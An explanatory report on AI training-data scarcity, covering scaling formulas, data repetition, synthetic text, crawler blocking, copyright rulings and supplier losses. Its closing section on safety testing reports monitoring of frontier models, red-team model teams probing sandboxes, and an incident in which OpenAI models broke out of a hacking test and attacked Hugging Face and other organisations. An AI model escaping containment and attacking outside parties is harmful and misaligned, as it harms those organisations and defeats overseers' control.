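During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of its training text. Developers track its loss, the error it makes on text it hasn't seen. Extra compute can pay for a larger model, more text, or both. Experiments with a model called Chinchilla showed that it is best to increase both in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. At six operations per weight for each token, this means:

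tokens needed = √(compute × 20 ÷ 6)

Developers who use a hundred times the compute therefore need ten times the text. At the usual fivefold yearly growth in training compute, they would need 2.2 times as much text each year. The Epoch AI paper *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) found that datasets actually grew slightly faster, 2.4-fold a year from 2010 to 2024.

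### Epoch AI's forecast

The 2022 version of the paper predicted that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. In a summary of the revised version, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date to about 2028, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032. They had learned that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than collections of books and scientific papers, and web pages are far more plentiful. Other researchers had also found that models can learn from the same text several times.

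| Stock | Estimate in trillions of tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 | not estimated |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 | not estimated |

Villalobos and colleagues base their estimate for indexed pages on the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each, at four bytes per token. They assume that 10 to 40% of this text is good enough to use, and that training on it repeatedly makes it worth three to five times as much. This gives an "effective stock" of around 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Without repetition, the 300 trillion would shrink to 60 to 100 trillion tokens of usable text.

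OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes the idea that developers have already reached the limit, quoting Elon Musk's claim that AI companies have exhausted all human data and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's phrase "peak data". Published dataset sizes also suggest that the claim is premature. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, and Meta used 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, both well below 60 trillion. Still, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now routinely repeat some or all of their training data.

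The 2028 date still looks reasonable. Epoch AI expected developers to use the whole effective stock once a training run reached 5 × 10^28 operations. *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the largest runs of 2024 may have used 3 × 10^26. If the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year, it would reach Epoch AI's level in early 2028. But GPT-5 probably used only about a fifth as much compute as the largest 2024 runs, so demand for text may be growing more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. The move to sparse models, which need more text, increases demand.

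### What repeated text is worth

To measure the value of repetition, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion weights. Some models went through the same text as many as 1,500 times. The team summarised the results in a formula:

effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R*, which sets how quickly repetition loses its value, is about 15.4. The formula assumes that a model learns part of the information in a token each time it trains on it, which leaves less to learn the next time. Each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before, so even endless repetition can't make the text worth more than 16.4U unique tokens.

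Training on the same text four times is worth as much as training once on 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times as much, and forty passes only 15.2 times. In a direct comparison that supports the four-pass figure, a model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion.

The formula is less reliable at high numbers of passes. It explains about 78% of the variation in the 182 runs used to fit it, and the team left out runs in which extra passes had made the model worse. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that loss starts to rise after too many passes because of overfitting, in which the model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. The figure for forty passes is therefore too optimistic for ordinary training methods.

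Uneven repetition can harm a model much earlier. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times significantly harmed the model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) found that repeating text within a tenth of the training data can waste compute, though its largest model had only 344 million weights.

### Losing half the text

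A developer that loses a random half of its text can use the same compute to make twice as many passes over the rest. The table applies the formula to this case. The last two columns show how many passes over the remaining half would fully make up for the loss, and how much extra compute those passes would take if the model stayed the same size.

| Passes planned | Value before the loss | Value after, with the same compute | Passes needed to recover | Extra compute |
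|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0U | 0.98U | 2.03 | 2% |
| 4 | 3.7U | 3.3U | 9.4 | 17% |
| 8 | 6.6U | 5.3U | 25 | 59% |
| 16 | 10.6U | 7.2U | no number is enough | – |
| 40 | 15.2U | 8.1U | no number is enough | – |

A developer that used each token once would hardly notice losing half its text. A developer already making more than about 11 passes over its text could not fully recover by repeating the remaining half more often, because that half is worth at most 8.2U tokens of fresh text, where U is the number of unique tokens before the loss.

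Even then, the damage to the model would be smaller than the table suggests. According to the formula, the part of the loss caused by limited text would rise by about 15% for the developer that planned 16 passes. But the damage may be greater for larger models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty for having less text grows with model size, whereas the standard Chinchilla formula treats it as constant.

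Losing the best half of the data would hurt more than losing a random half, but the developer could respond by relaxing its quality filters. One widely used filter keeps only 2.4% of a 280-trillion-token collection of web pages. In Jha and colleagues' tests, training with one pass over raw pages worked better than 32 passes over strictly filtered text. They expect something between these extremes to work best.

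### Training with plentiful compute and scarce text

Kim and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become if a developer had only 200 million tokens but unlimited compute. They first tried the usual method of making more passes over the data and enlarging the model, which stopped helping once the model overfitted.

They then adjusted weight decay, a technique that pulls a model's weights towards zero during training to discourage memorisation. The best setting was up to 30 times the usual one, and with it larger models kept improving. An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained models, helped even more because each model had learned somewhat different things from the same text.

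The table shows how much extra text each method was worth. If demand for text grows 2.2-fold a year, a method that doubles what the text is worth delays the limit by about ten months. The last column uses this rate and assumes the same gains hold for much larger models. The figure for masking comes from Xu and colleagues, who also trained their models on copies of the text with some tokens hidden.

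| Method | Text it was worth | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model with 1.4 billion weights | 2.1 times | 11 months |
| Five such models combined | 3.75 times | 20 months |
| Unlimited number and size of models (extrapolated) | 5.2 times | 2 years |
| Masking, on top of strong weight decay | 1.3 times | 4 months |

Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into one small model that kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage, so users wouldn't have to pay to run several models at once. In another test, they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a single model trained on all 73 billion with a standard method. They put this saving at 17.5-fold, but the result covers only one subject and a model that had already learned from ordinary text.

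Later work has refined these methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting to the formula for loss and finds that strong weight decay cuts this penalty by about 70%. *q0* (2026) builds an ensemble with less compute by saving several versions of a model during one training run. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) achieves further gains by combining better tuning with ensembling.

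Strong weight decay also weakened the case for diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. They had seemed to perform much better than left-to-right models when text was scarce, but the difference almost disappeared when Xu and colleagues trained both kinds with strong weight decay.

The main doubt about all these results is whether they hold at the scale of frontier training. Kim and colleagues found a roughly constant saving between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, but frontier developers use tens of trillions. Much research in this field uses even less data than Kim and colleagues did. The public benchmark Slowrun, described in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), gives researchers just 100 million tokens.

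### Synthetic text and model collapse

Developers can also use AI models to write training text. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Human writers would be far more expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing full time could produce 70 trillion words a year, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

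A model's output contains less variety than the text it learned from, with fewer rare facts and less unusual phrasing. If the next model learns only from this output, they become rarer still, and after several generations the text is uniform and unrealistic. Researchers call this model collapse. It is a risk for developers that repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones without including enough human text. According to Villalobos and colleagues, using more varied data or mixing in human text reduces the problem.

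Kim and colleagues (2025) tested one round of this process by training a new model on the original 200 million tokens plus text written by an earlier model of the same size. The new model was clearly better than the earlier one. This shows that training on model output need not cause collapse, though it does not show what would happen after many rounds.

A safer method is to have a model rephrase human text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with 32 rephrasings of each document worked as well as training on 1.48 times as much original text, though the benefit seemed to level off after that. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64, and inserting explanations of how each part of a document led to the next raised it to 1.80.

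Some of this gain may have come from the rephrasing model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on vastly more text than the 200 million original tokens and could have passed on some of that knowledge. The team's further tests suggest that this doesn't explain all of the gain. But a frontier developer has no stronger model to learn from, so it might gain less.

### Other media, private archives and checkable tasks

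Code is one of the easiest substitutes for ordinary text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's training text with Python code without harming its performance on language tasks. They suggest doubling a dataset with code and then training on it for four passes, which yields eight times as many training tokens with little loss in performance. Developers that already train on plenty of code would gain less.

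Images and video offer more data but are harder to use. Villalobos and colleagues count each image or second of video as about 30 tokens, and conclude that the existing stock is too small to prevent a shortage. A second of video contains far more detail than 30 words, most of it irrelevant to language, so the conversion is a poor measure of how much a model would learn.

Social media and messaging apps hold perhaps 2,000 trillion tokens of text that search engines can't reach. Using all of it would delay the limit by only about a year and a half, because demand for training data grows so quickly. Much of it is private and low-quality, and rival companies control different parts of it.

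Licensed archives of books, journals and newspapers raise fewer privacy problems, but Epoch AI's 2022 estimate implied that there are only about 5 trillion tokens of such material. This material is valuable more for its quality than its quantity. The experiment with mathematical text showed that a developer with enough compute can improve a model a great deal using a small specialised collection.

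Reinforcement learning may avoid the need for more human text in fields such as mathematics and programming, where developers can generate new problems with checkable answers. But many useful tasks, such as writing a persuasive report, have no answer a computer can easily check.

In 2025, there was also doubt about whether this kind of training taught models anything new. *Slowdown After 2028* describes a study in which models trained this way solved more problems than the original models when both had only a few attempts. With enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test, the original models solved more. This suggests that the training mostly made models better at finding answers they could already produce.

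That doubt looks weaker in 2026, because capabilities have kept rising at their usual rate as developers expanded this kind of training. But pretraining also improved during that time, so the trend can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### Sparse models may run short sooner

Sparse models such as DeepSeek-V3 use only some of their weights for each token. They get more capability from the same compute, but *Slowdown After 2028* argues that they need much more text to do so. It cites measurements showing that a model using an eighth of its weights learns best from about three times as many tokens per active weight as an ordinary (dense) model. A model using a thirty-second of its weights learns best from six times as many.

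Meta found that about 40 tokens per weight was best for its large dense model, Llama 3.1 405B. At six times that ratio, a sparse model would train on 240 tokens per weight, compared with the 20 in Epoch AI's forecast, and would need about 3.5 times as much text for the same compute. Developers would reach the limit with a twelfth of the compute Epoch AI expected, about a year and a half sooner if compute grows fivefold a year. DeepSeek trained V3 on even more text, 400 tokens per active weight.

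Sparse models also gain less from repetition. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, small dense models could make eight passes over the same data with little harm, while the performance of sparse models began to decline at four. Each part of a sparse model is trained on only some of the text, so it memorises the repeated examples more easily. The damage depended on a model's total number of weights, not just the number active.

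In these experiments, sparse models beat dense ones up to 16 passes through the same text and fell behind only at 32. Randomly hiding parts of the text or switching off parts of the model during training kept sparse models ahead beyond 64 passes, though no method fully matched training on new text. Mixing repeated scientific papers with new web pages also reduced the harm from repetition.

A developer could also use a less sparse model, which needs less text. The forum post estimates that a 2026 model trained with 4 × 10^27 operations would ideally need 400 trillion tokens if it used a thirty-second of its weights, but 280 trillion if it used an eighth. Six passes over 46 trillion tokens would supply the smaller amount. These amounts make the most efficient use of compute. A developer with less text could still train the model, but less efficiently.

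One commenter on the post doubted that repeating such large datasets would help much. A collection of 40 trillion tokens contains many explanations of the same ideas in different words, so a second pass might add less than it does in small experiments. A reply pointed out that ordinary scaling measurements already include this overlap. Nobody in the discussion knew of a test that compared the value of repetition across datasets of very different sizes.

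### How scarce text increases demand for chips

Almost every way to cope with scarce text uses more compute. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, getting the lowest loss from 100 million tokens took about 7,000 times as much compute as a single pass with a model of the usual size. The five-model ensemble that made 200 million tokens as useful as 3.75 times that many took roughly 11,000 times as much compute, assuming 16 passes per model. No frontier developer could increase the compute for its largest runs by that much, so developers would get only part of the possible data savings.

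Generating synthetic text also takes a lot of compute. Making 32 rephrasings of every document in a 10-trillion-token dataset would produce about 180 trillion new tokens. Even a small model with 8 billion weights would need around 2.9 × 10^24 operations to generate them, almost as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The developer would then need more compute to train on the new text.

Adding chips can't always make up for missing text quickly, because each training step can't start until the one before it finishes. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the best results with unlimited compute can require so many steps that training takes too long to be practical. However many chips a developer has, it may therefore have to accept a worse model to meet a release date.

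How much compute a developer spends this way will depend on prices. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) calculates that as text becomes more expensive, the cheapest way to reach a given result is to use a smaller dataset and make more passes over it. If publishers charge more for their archives, developers have a reason to buy fewer archives and more chips.

A shortage of chips reduces demand for text. A developer that loses nine-tenths of its compute needs only about a third as much text for its next model, so the shortage delays the point at which text runs out. But if the developer also loses much of its text, it may not have enough compute for the extra training passes, larger models and synthetic data that would make up for the loss.

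## Losing access to data overnight

Developers can lose access to data long before they run out of it. Since 2023, many websites have blocked AI companies, authors and publishers have won money and rulings in court, and two important suppliers of custom training data have each lost a major customer. No frontier release is publicly known to have been delayed as a result. Developers kept most of the text they had already copied, and they could usually find another supplier.

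### Websites that block crawlers

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and save copies. A website's owner can request that crawlers stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. The file has no legal force, but the major search engines follow it.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) measured how quickly websites were restricting access to their data. It drew its sample from C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three free collections of web text that many developers use. The sample combined the 2,000 largest sites in each collection, about 3,950 distinct sites, with 10,000 chosen at random from those that appear in all three. The study then used an archive of old web pages to trace each site's rules on data access and use from 2016 to April 2024.

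| Text on sites fully closed to at least one AI developer or web archive | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All text in the three collections | about 1% | 5 to 7% |
| Text from the largest sites | under 3% | 20 to 33% |
| Text from news sites among the largest | 3% | nearly 45% |

The rise began in mid-2023, just after OpenAI and Google gave website owners separate names to block for AI crawling.

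These figures overstate the loss to any one developer, because a site counts as closed if it blocks even one of the listed crawlers. Among the largest sites in C4, restrictions blocked OpenAI from 25.9% of the text, Anthropic from 13.3% and Meta from 4.1%. The restrictions also didn't affect text that developers had already copied. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, and the newest pages in Dolma date from June 2023. Even a 7% loss would do little harm by itself, because developers can usually make up for much larger losses by training on the remaining text more times.

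Many more sites forbid crawling in their terms of service, and these bans covered 45 to 55% of the text. Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore the terms, although the terms might help a website owner in court.

Some sites now charge for data they used to provide for free. Reddit began charging for large-scale access to its posts in 2023 and has since licensed them to Google and OpenAI.

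Technical barriers have also become stronger. Cloudflare (2025), which manages traffic for about 20% of the web, announced on 1 July 2025 that it would block AI crawlers by default. In practice, it asks the owner of each new site at sign-up whether to allow them. Previously, crawlers had access unless the owner blocked them, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025). Cloudflare can enforce a block, whereas compliance with robots.txt is voluntary.

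The default applies to new sites and owners can change it, so the 20% does not measure how much text was lost. But more than a million customers had chosen to block AI crawlers in the ten months before the announcement. A personal blog post, *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults*, describes stricter settings from July 2026 that block even crawlers with a verified identity unless the site owner allows their category.

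### What the courts have required

A developer that loses a copyright case may have to pay for past copying, delete the files it copied, or withdraw a model it trained on them. Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to pay and delete files but did not require it to withdraw any models.

Authors had sued Anthropic for downloading millions of books from two pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. He also ruled that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use, according to The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025) reports that Alsup gave preliminary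 approval that September. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on 20 July 2026 in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

| Remedy | Did Anthropic have to do it? | Cost to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for past copying | Yes, about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books | Money |
| Deletion of copied files | Yes, the pirated files | Text for future training, unless it buys new copies |
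| Withdrawal of a trained model | No | Sales, and the time needed to train a replacement |

The $1.5 billion payment was large for a copyright case, but Anthropic spent that much on compute about every 24 days in the second quarter of 2026.

Deleting the files probably hurt Anthropic even less. Anthropic told the court that it had not trained any of its commercially released language models on the two libraries. The 482,460 books are also a small share of the text a frontier model needs. At roughly 130,000 tokens each, they contain about 63 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of what Alibaba used to train Qwen 3. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy copies of the same books and train on those. The court refused one author's request to stop Anthropic from training on scanned books.

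Another asked for the deletion of Anthropic's models. The court rejected this as beyond what the settlement could provide, which leaves open whether a judge could order it after a trial. Anthropic could still face such a demand, because the settlement covers only the listed books and only its conduct before 25 August 2025, and it excludes claims about what the models write. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed new lawsuits. Several appeals against the settlement are pending, mostly over lawyers' fees.

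An order to withdraw a model would do far more damage than a fine. A developer whose compute is cut can keep improving its best model, but one ordered to withdraw that model would have to train a replacement without the disputed text. If its stock of chips had grown 3.4-fold since the original run, repeating a six-month run would take a little under two months. The developer would then have to test the new model, and meanwhile it could sell only older models that hadn't learned from the same text, if it had any.

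The first federal appeals ruling on AI training went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw and trained it on about 25,000 memos based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court decisions. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that the ruling has limited reach because ROSS's system only found existing passages and didn't write new text.

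For frontier developers, the most important part of the ruling is that the Third Circuit counted harm to a developing market for training data as a reason to reject fair use. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with two Californian rulings from June 2025. In one, Judge Alsup held that copyright doesn't entitle authors to such a market. In the other, Judge Vince Chhabria called the market irrelevant and ruled for Meta, but warned that a flood of competing AI-written works could defeat fair use in a future case. If other courts follow the Third Circuit, developers may have to buy licences for text they now use for free.

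*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported on 5 November that American courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. The main cases against OpenAI and Microsoft are pending. Lawsuits tend to give developers plenty of warning, however. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, six years before the appeals ruling, and a large developer could use that much time to license or replace the disputed text.

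### Scale AI: a rival buys the supplier

Developers also pay outside firms for data that doesn't exist on the web. These firms hire people to write example answers, rate a model's output and design practice tasks. The work can reveal what a developer is trying to teach its next model, which is a good reason to avoid a supplier that a rival partly owns.

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the data-labeling firm Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, at first said her company would keep using Scale (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). Within days an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company was ending its work with Scale.

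Meta's purchase was probably not the main reason OpenAI phased out its work with Scale. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that OpenAI was already winding down the work because it needed more specialised experts (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). OpenAI had an interest in playing down its dependence on Scale, but Forbes had reported the same wind-down earlier.

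Google had planned to pay Scale $200 million in 2025 and was talking to Scale's competitors about moving its business, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Google may cut ties with Scale AI after Meta’s $14.3B stake* (Çelebi, 2025). The report of Google's departure relies on unnamed sources, as does a similar report about Microsoft.

### Mercor: hackers breach the supplier

One firm that gained work from OpenAI was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to train AI models. In spring 2026 Mercor confirmed that hackers had breached its systems. They got in through LiteLLM, a free tool developers use to connect their programs to AI services. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* reports that the hackers posted samples of what they claimed was stolen data.

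Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely. WIRED first reported the pause, and a Meta spokesman confirmed it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. OpenAI investigated whether hackers had obtained its training data but kept its projects running, according to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor*.

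| Supplier | Developer | Response | Length | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | OpenAI | Phased out the work (confirmed) | Permanent, as far as is known | Several firms, including Mercor |
| Scale AI | Google | Planned to leave (reported) | Not known | In talks with Scale's competitors |
| Scale AI | Microsoft | Planned to leave (reported) | Not known | Not known |
| Mercor | Meta | Paused all projects (confirmed) | Apparently still paused in July 2026 | Not known |
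| Mercor | OpenAI | Investigated and continued | No pause | None needed |

Neither Meta nor Mercor has published a list of the projects that stopped. Meta's stake in Scale gave it an obvious alternative, but it isn't publicly known whether Scale took over the work. Claw Times, a weak source, reported that contractors on Meta's projects couldn't log paid hours during the pause. If that is right, some of them may have found other work, which would make the projects slower to restart.

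Mercor kept its other customers after the breach. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them and described Meta as a customer Mercor had lost. By then, investors were discussing a $20 billion valuation for the company, twice its value the previous October.

### Why stored data is only a partial cushion

A developer that loses access to a website or supplier usually keeps the data it has already collected, but some kinds of data lose value faster than others.

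| Data | What the developer still has | What it stops getting |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | All the pages it has saved | Recent news, discoveries and software manuals |
| Expert ratings and answers | Work on earlier models | Corrections of the newest model's mistakes |
| Custom training tasks | Tasks already delivered | Tasks hard enough for the next model |

Old web text remains useful for years because grammar, history and mathematics change slowly. New pages add so little to the total that losing them hardly affects a model's general ability, though the model would know less and less about recent events. A developer can partly solve this by letting the trained model search the web, but websites can block that too. Cloudflare, for example, lets site owners set separate rules for crawlers that collect training data and those that fetch pages to answer a user's question.

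Expert ratings become outdated faster because they apply to a particular model's answers. Once a newer model has stopped making a mistake, more examples of that mistake do little to improve it.

Custom tasks for reinforcement learning wear out for a similar reason. In one common method, a model tries the same task several times and learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts. If all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, it learns nothing. Suppose the model makes eight independent attempts at each task:

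| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Share of tasks with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 8% |

As a model's success rate on a set of tasks rises from 50% to 99%, those tasks become useful for training less than a tenth as often. A reserve of unused tasks can cover a short interruption, but it loses value as the model improves. Developers whose models improve fastest therefore depend most on deliveries of new tasks.

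A developer can also cut off its own supply of new data. In April 2026 Meta started recording its employees' computer activity to improve its AI systems, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026). In June it suspended the programme after a security lapse let the whole staff see the recordings, including keystrokes and conversations, according to the OECD's *Meta Pauses AI Employee Monitoring Program After Internal Data Leak* (2026). Meta then got no new recordings, though it could still have used the ones it already had unless it deleted them.

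### Incumbents and newcomers

Newcomers can download old web text for free, which reduces the advantage of established developers that crawled much of the web before sites restricted access. Common Crawl, the archive used to build C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, has saved hundreds of billions of pages since 2008.

Newcomers had an advantage at first, because website owners blocked the crawlers they had heard of. Cohere, a smaller developer, was blocked from only 4.9% of the text on C4's largest sites, less than a fifth of the share blocked for OpenAI. Cloudflare's default weakens this advantage because it can block unfamiliar crawlers too.

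Google is in the strongest position because websites need its search crawler to bring them readers. Only 1.0% of the text on C4's largest sites was closed to that crawler. *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults* warns that Google also uses the crawler for AI, so an owner who blocks all AI crawlers may lose search traffic by mistake. But Google lets sites refuse AI training separately, and sites with 9.8% of the text had done so.

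Money gives incumbents a clearer advantage. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and keep growing, which few startups could do. A newcomer may also be unable to buy the data at any price. ROSS, which no longer operates, asked Thomson Reuters for a licence before it turned to the memos, but Thomson Reuters refused.

### Whether any release has slipped

DeepSeek's R2 is the closest example of a frontier release delayed by data. Slow data labelling reportedly contributed to the delay, but that is different from losing access to data, and failed training runs on Huawei chips seem to have mattered more.

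Meta is the company most likely to have had a hidden delay, since it lost Mercor's work and its own employee data within a few months. Outsiders can't tell whether these losses delayed a model, because developers rarely explain their release dates in detail. Meta could also have moved the work elsewhere before any release was due.

Switching suppliers works only if the other suppliers are still running. Many AI companies use the same software, so one attack could affect several of them at the same time. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that hackers compromised LiteLLM again in October 2026. The malicious version was online for only about two hours, but users downloaded it some 49,000 times. If a similar attack hit all the main data suppliers at once, developers would have to rely on tasks they had already bought until at least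 one supplier was safe to use again.

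## Whether a shortage gives safety testers more time

Losing chips or data can delay a model by months, but safety testers may get no extra time, because the model can also reach them late. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models on purpose to make them safer. In a deliberate delay, unlike a shortage, the developer keeps its chips and can use them for something else.

### The testing window

The testing window is the time between when testers can first run a model and when the developer releases it. Release here includes the start of internal use by the developer's staff, so each model has two windows, one before internal use and a longer one before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which the company trains and tests a model in sealed-off computer environments, lets employees use it for practical work, and then offers it to the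 public. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

In the table below, a developer plans to finish training in week 0, start internal use in week 2 and release the model in week 12. A shortage then delays the developer by eight weeks.

| Case | Testable | Internal use | Public release | Window before internal use | Window before public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
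| As planned | Week 0 | Week 2 | Week 12 | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Training finishes late | Week 8 | Week 10 | Week 20 | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Only public serving starts late | Week 0 | Week 2 | Week 20 | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Training finishes late and the developer hurries | Week 8 | Week 9 | Week 15 | 1 week | 7 weeks |

If a shortage makes training finish eight weeks late, every later date also moves back eight weeks, and testers gain no time. If the developer lacks only the chips to serve the public, testers get eight more weeks before the public release. They get no more time before internal use, though, because a few thousand employees need far fewer chips than millions of customers.

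In the last row, the developer fears losing customers and makes up five of the eight lost weeks by testing less. If it kept the original release date, testers would have only four weeks.

Testers can sometimes start before training ends, on intermediate versions called checkpoints. A run that continues slowly on fewer chips would then give them more time than the table shows. But the finished model may behave differently from the checkpoint. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that a former OpenAI employee called relying on checkpoints bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that its checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.

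The crunch of early 2026 most resembled a shortage of compute for serving models, since Anthropic seems to have protected its research while it rationed customers' usage. A halt in Taiwan's chip production would delay both training and serving.

### What testing uses up

Running a set of standard tests takes few chips. If testers give a model 1,000 long tasks, with ten tries at each and 100,000 tokens per try, the model writes a billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips produces about 10,000 tokens a second in long agent sessions, so one rack would need about 28 hours. Testing five checkpoints, each with and without its safeguards, would take twelve days on one rack or a little over a day on ten racks, which OpenAI could find even in a severe shortage.

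Other parts of safety testing are harder to speed up with chips. To find out whether someone could misuse a model to make a biological weapon, a developer needs special datasets, outside experts and a version of the model with extra training to bring out abilities that might otherwise stay hidden. Somebody then has to read the results and decide whether a strange one comes from a fault in the test or in the model.

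Developers also have to prepare for outside testing. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints and, for tests in cybersecurity and biology, versions with fewer safeguards. It has also let some organisations read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A developer has to protect these models and their reasoning against theft and leaks, which takes staff who could otherwise be preparing the product.

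Monitoring and safety research need more compute than standard tests. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external uses, so the compute needed for monitoring grows with use. It also runs teams of its strongest models that continuously try to break out of its sealed-off environments. Safety researchers train and alter models to learn how to make them behave, which requires the same chips used to make models more capable. A shortage would therefore hurt safety research more than standard tests.

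### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to it. Six people familiar with the team's work said it never got anything close to this (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1 to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

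The pledge was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 to 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The share that the New Yorker reported would fit the last schedule. Even if that schedule kept the pledge, the team could have done little before it got most of its chips in the fourth year, and it lasted ten months.

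OpenAI divided its compute every quarter, and researchers who needed more in between could ask for "flex" compute. Managers routinely turned down requests from the Superalignment team. A sudden shortage would leave little flex compute for anyone, and a team with a small budget and little influence would probably be among the first to go without. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, blamed the company's priorities as well as the lack of chips, writing when he resigned that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

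### When developers hurry

*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests. Citing eight people familiar with the matter, the newspaper reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations. Testers of GPT-4 had had six months. The sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

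OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation saves time on the test runs, but it doesn't address the other complaint, that OpenAI had given extra training only to older and weaker models when testing for dangerous abilities.

METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release that month, said it had "relatively little time" for the testing. The quotation comes from TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*, a weak source, but it is consistent with the Financial Times report.

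The hurry continued into 2026. Two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next. The employees spoke anonymously, but the newspaper saw messages in which they raised the concerns. Months later, in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

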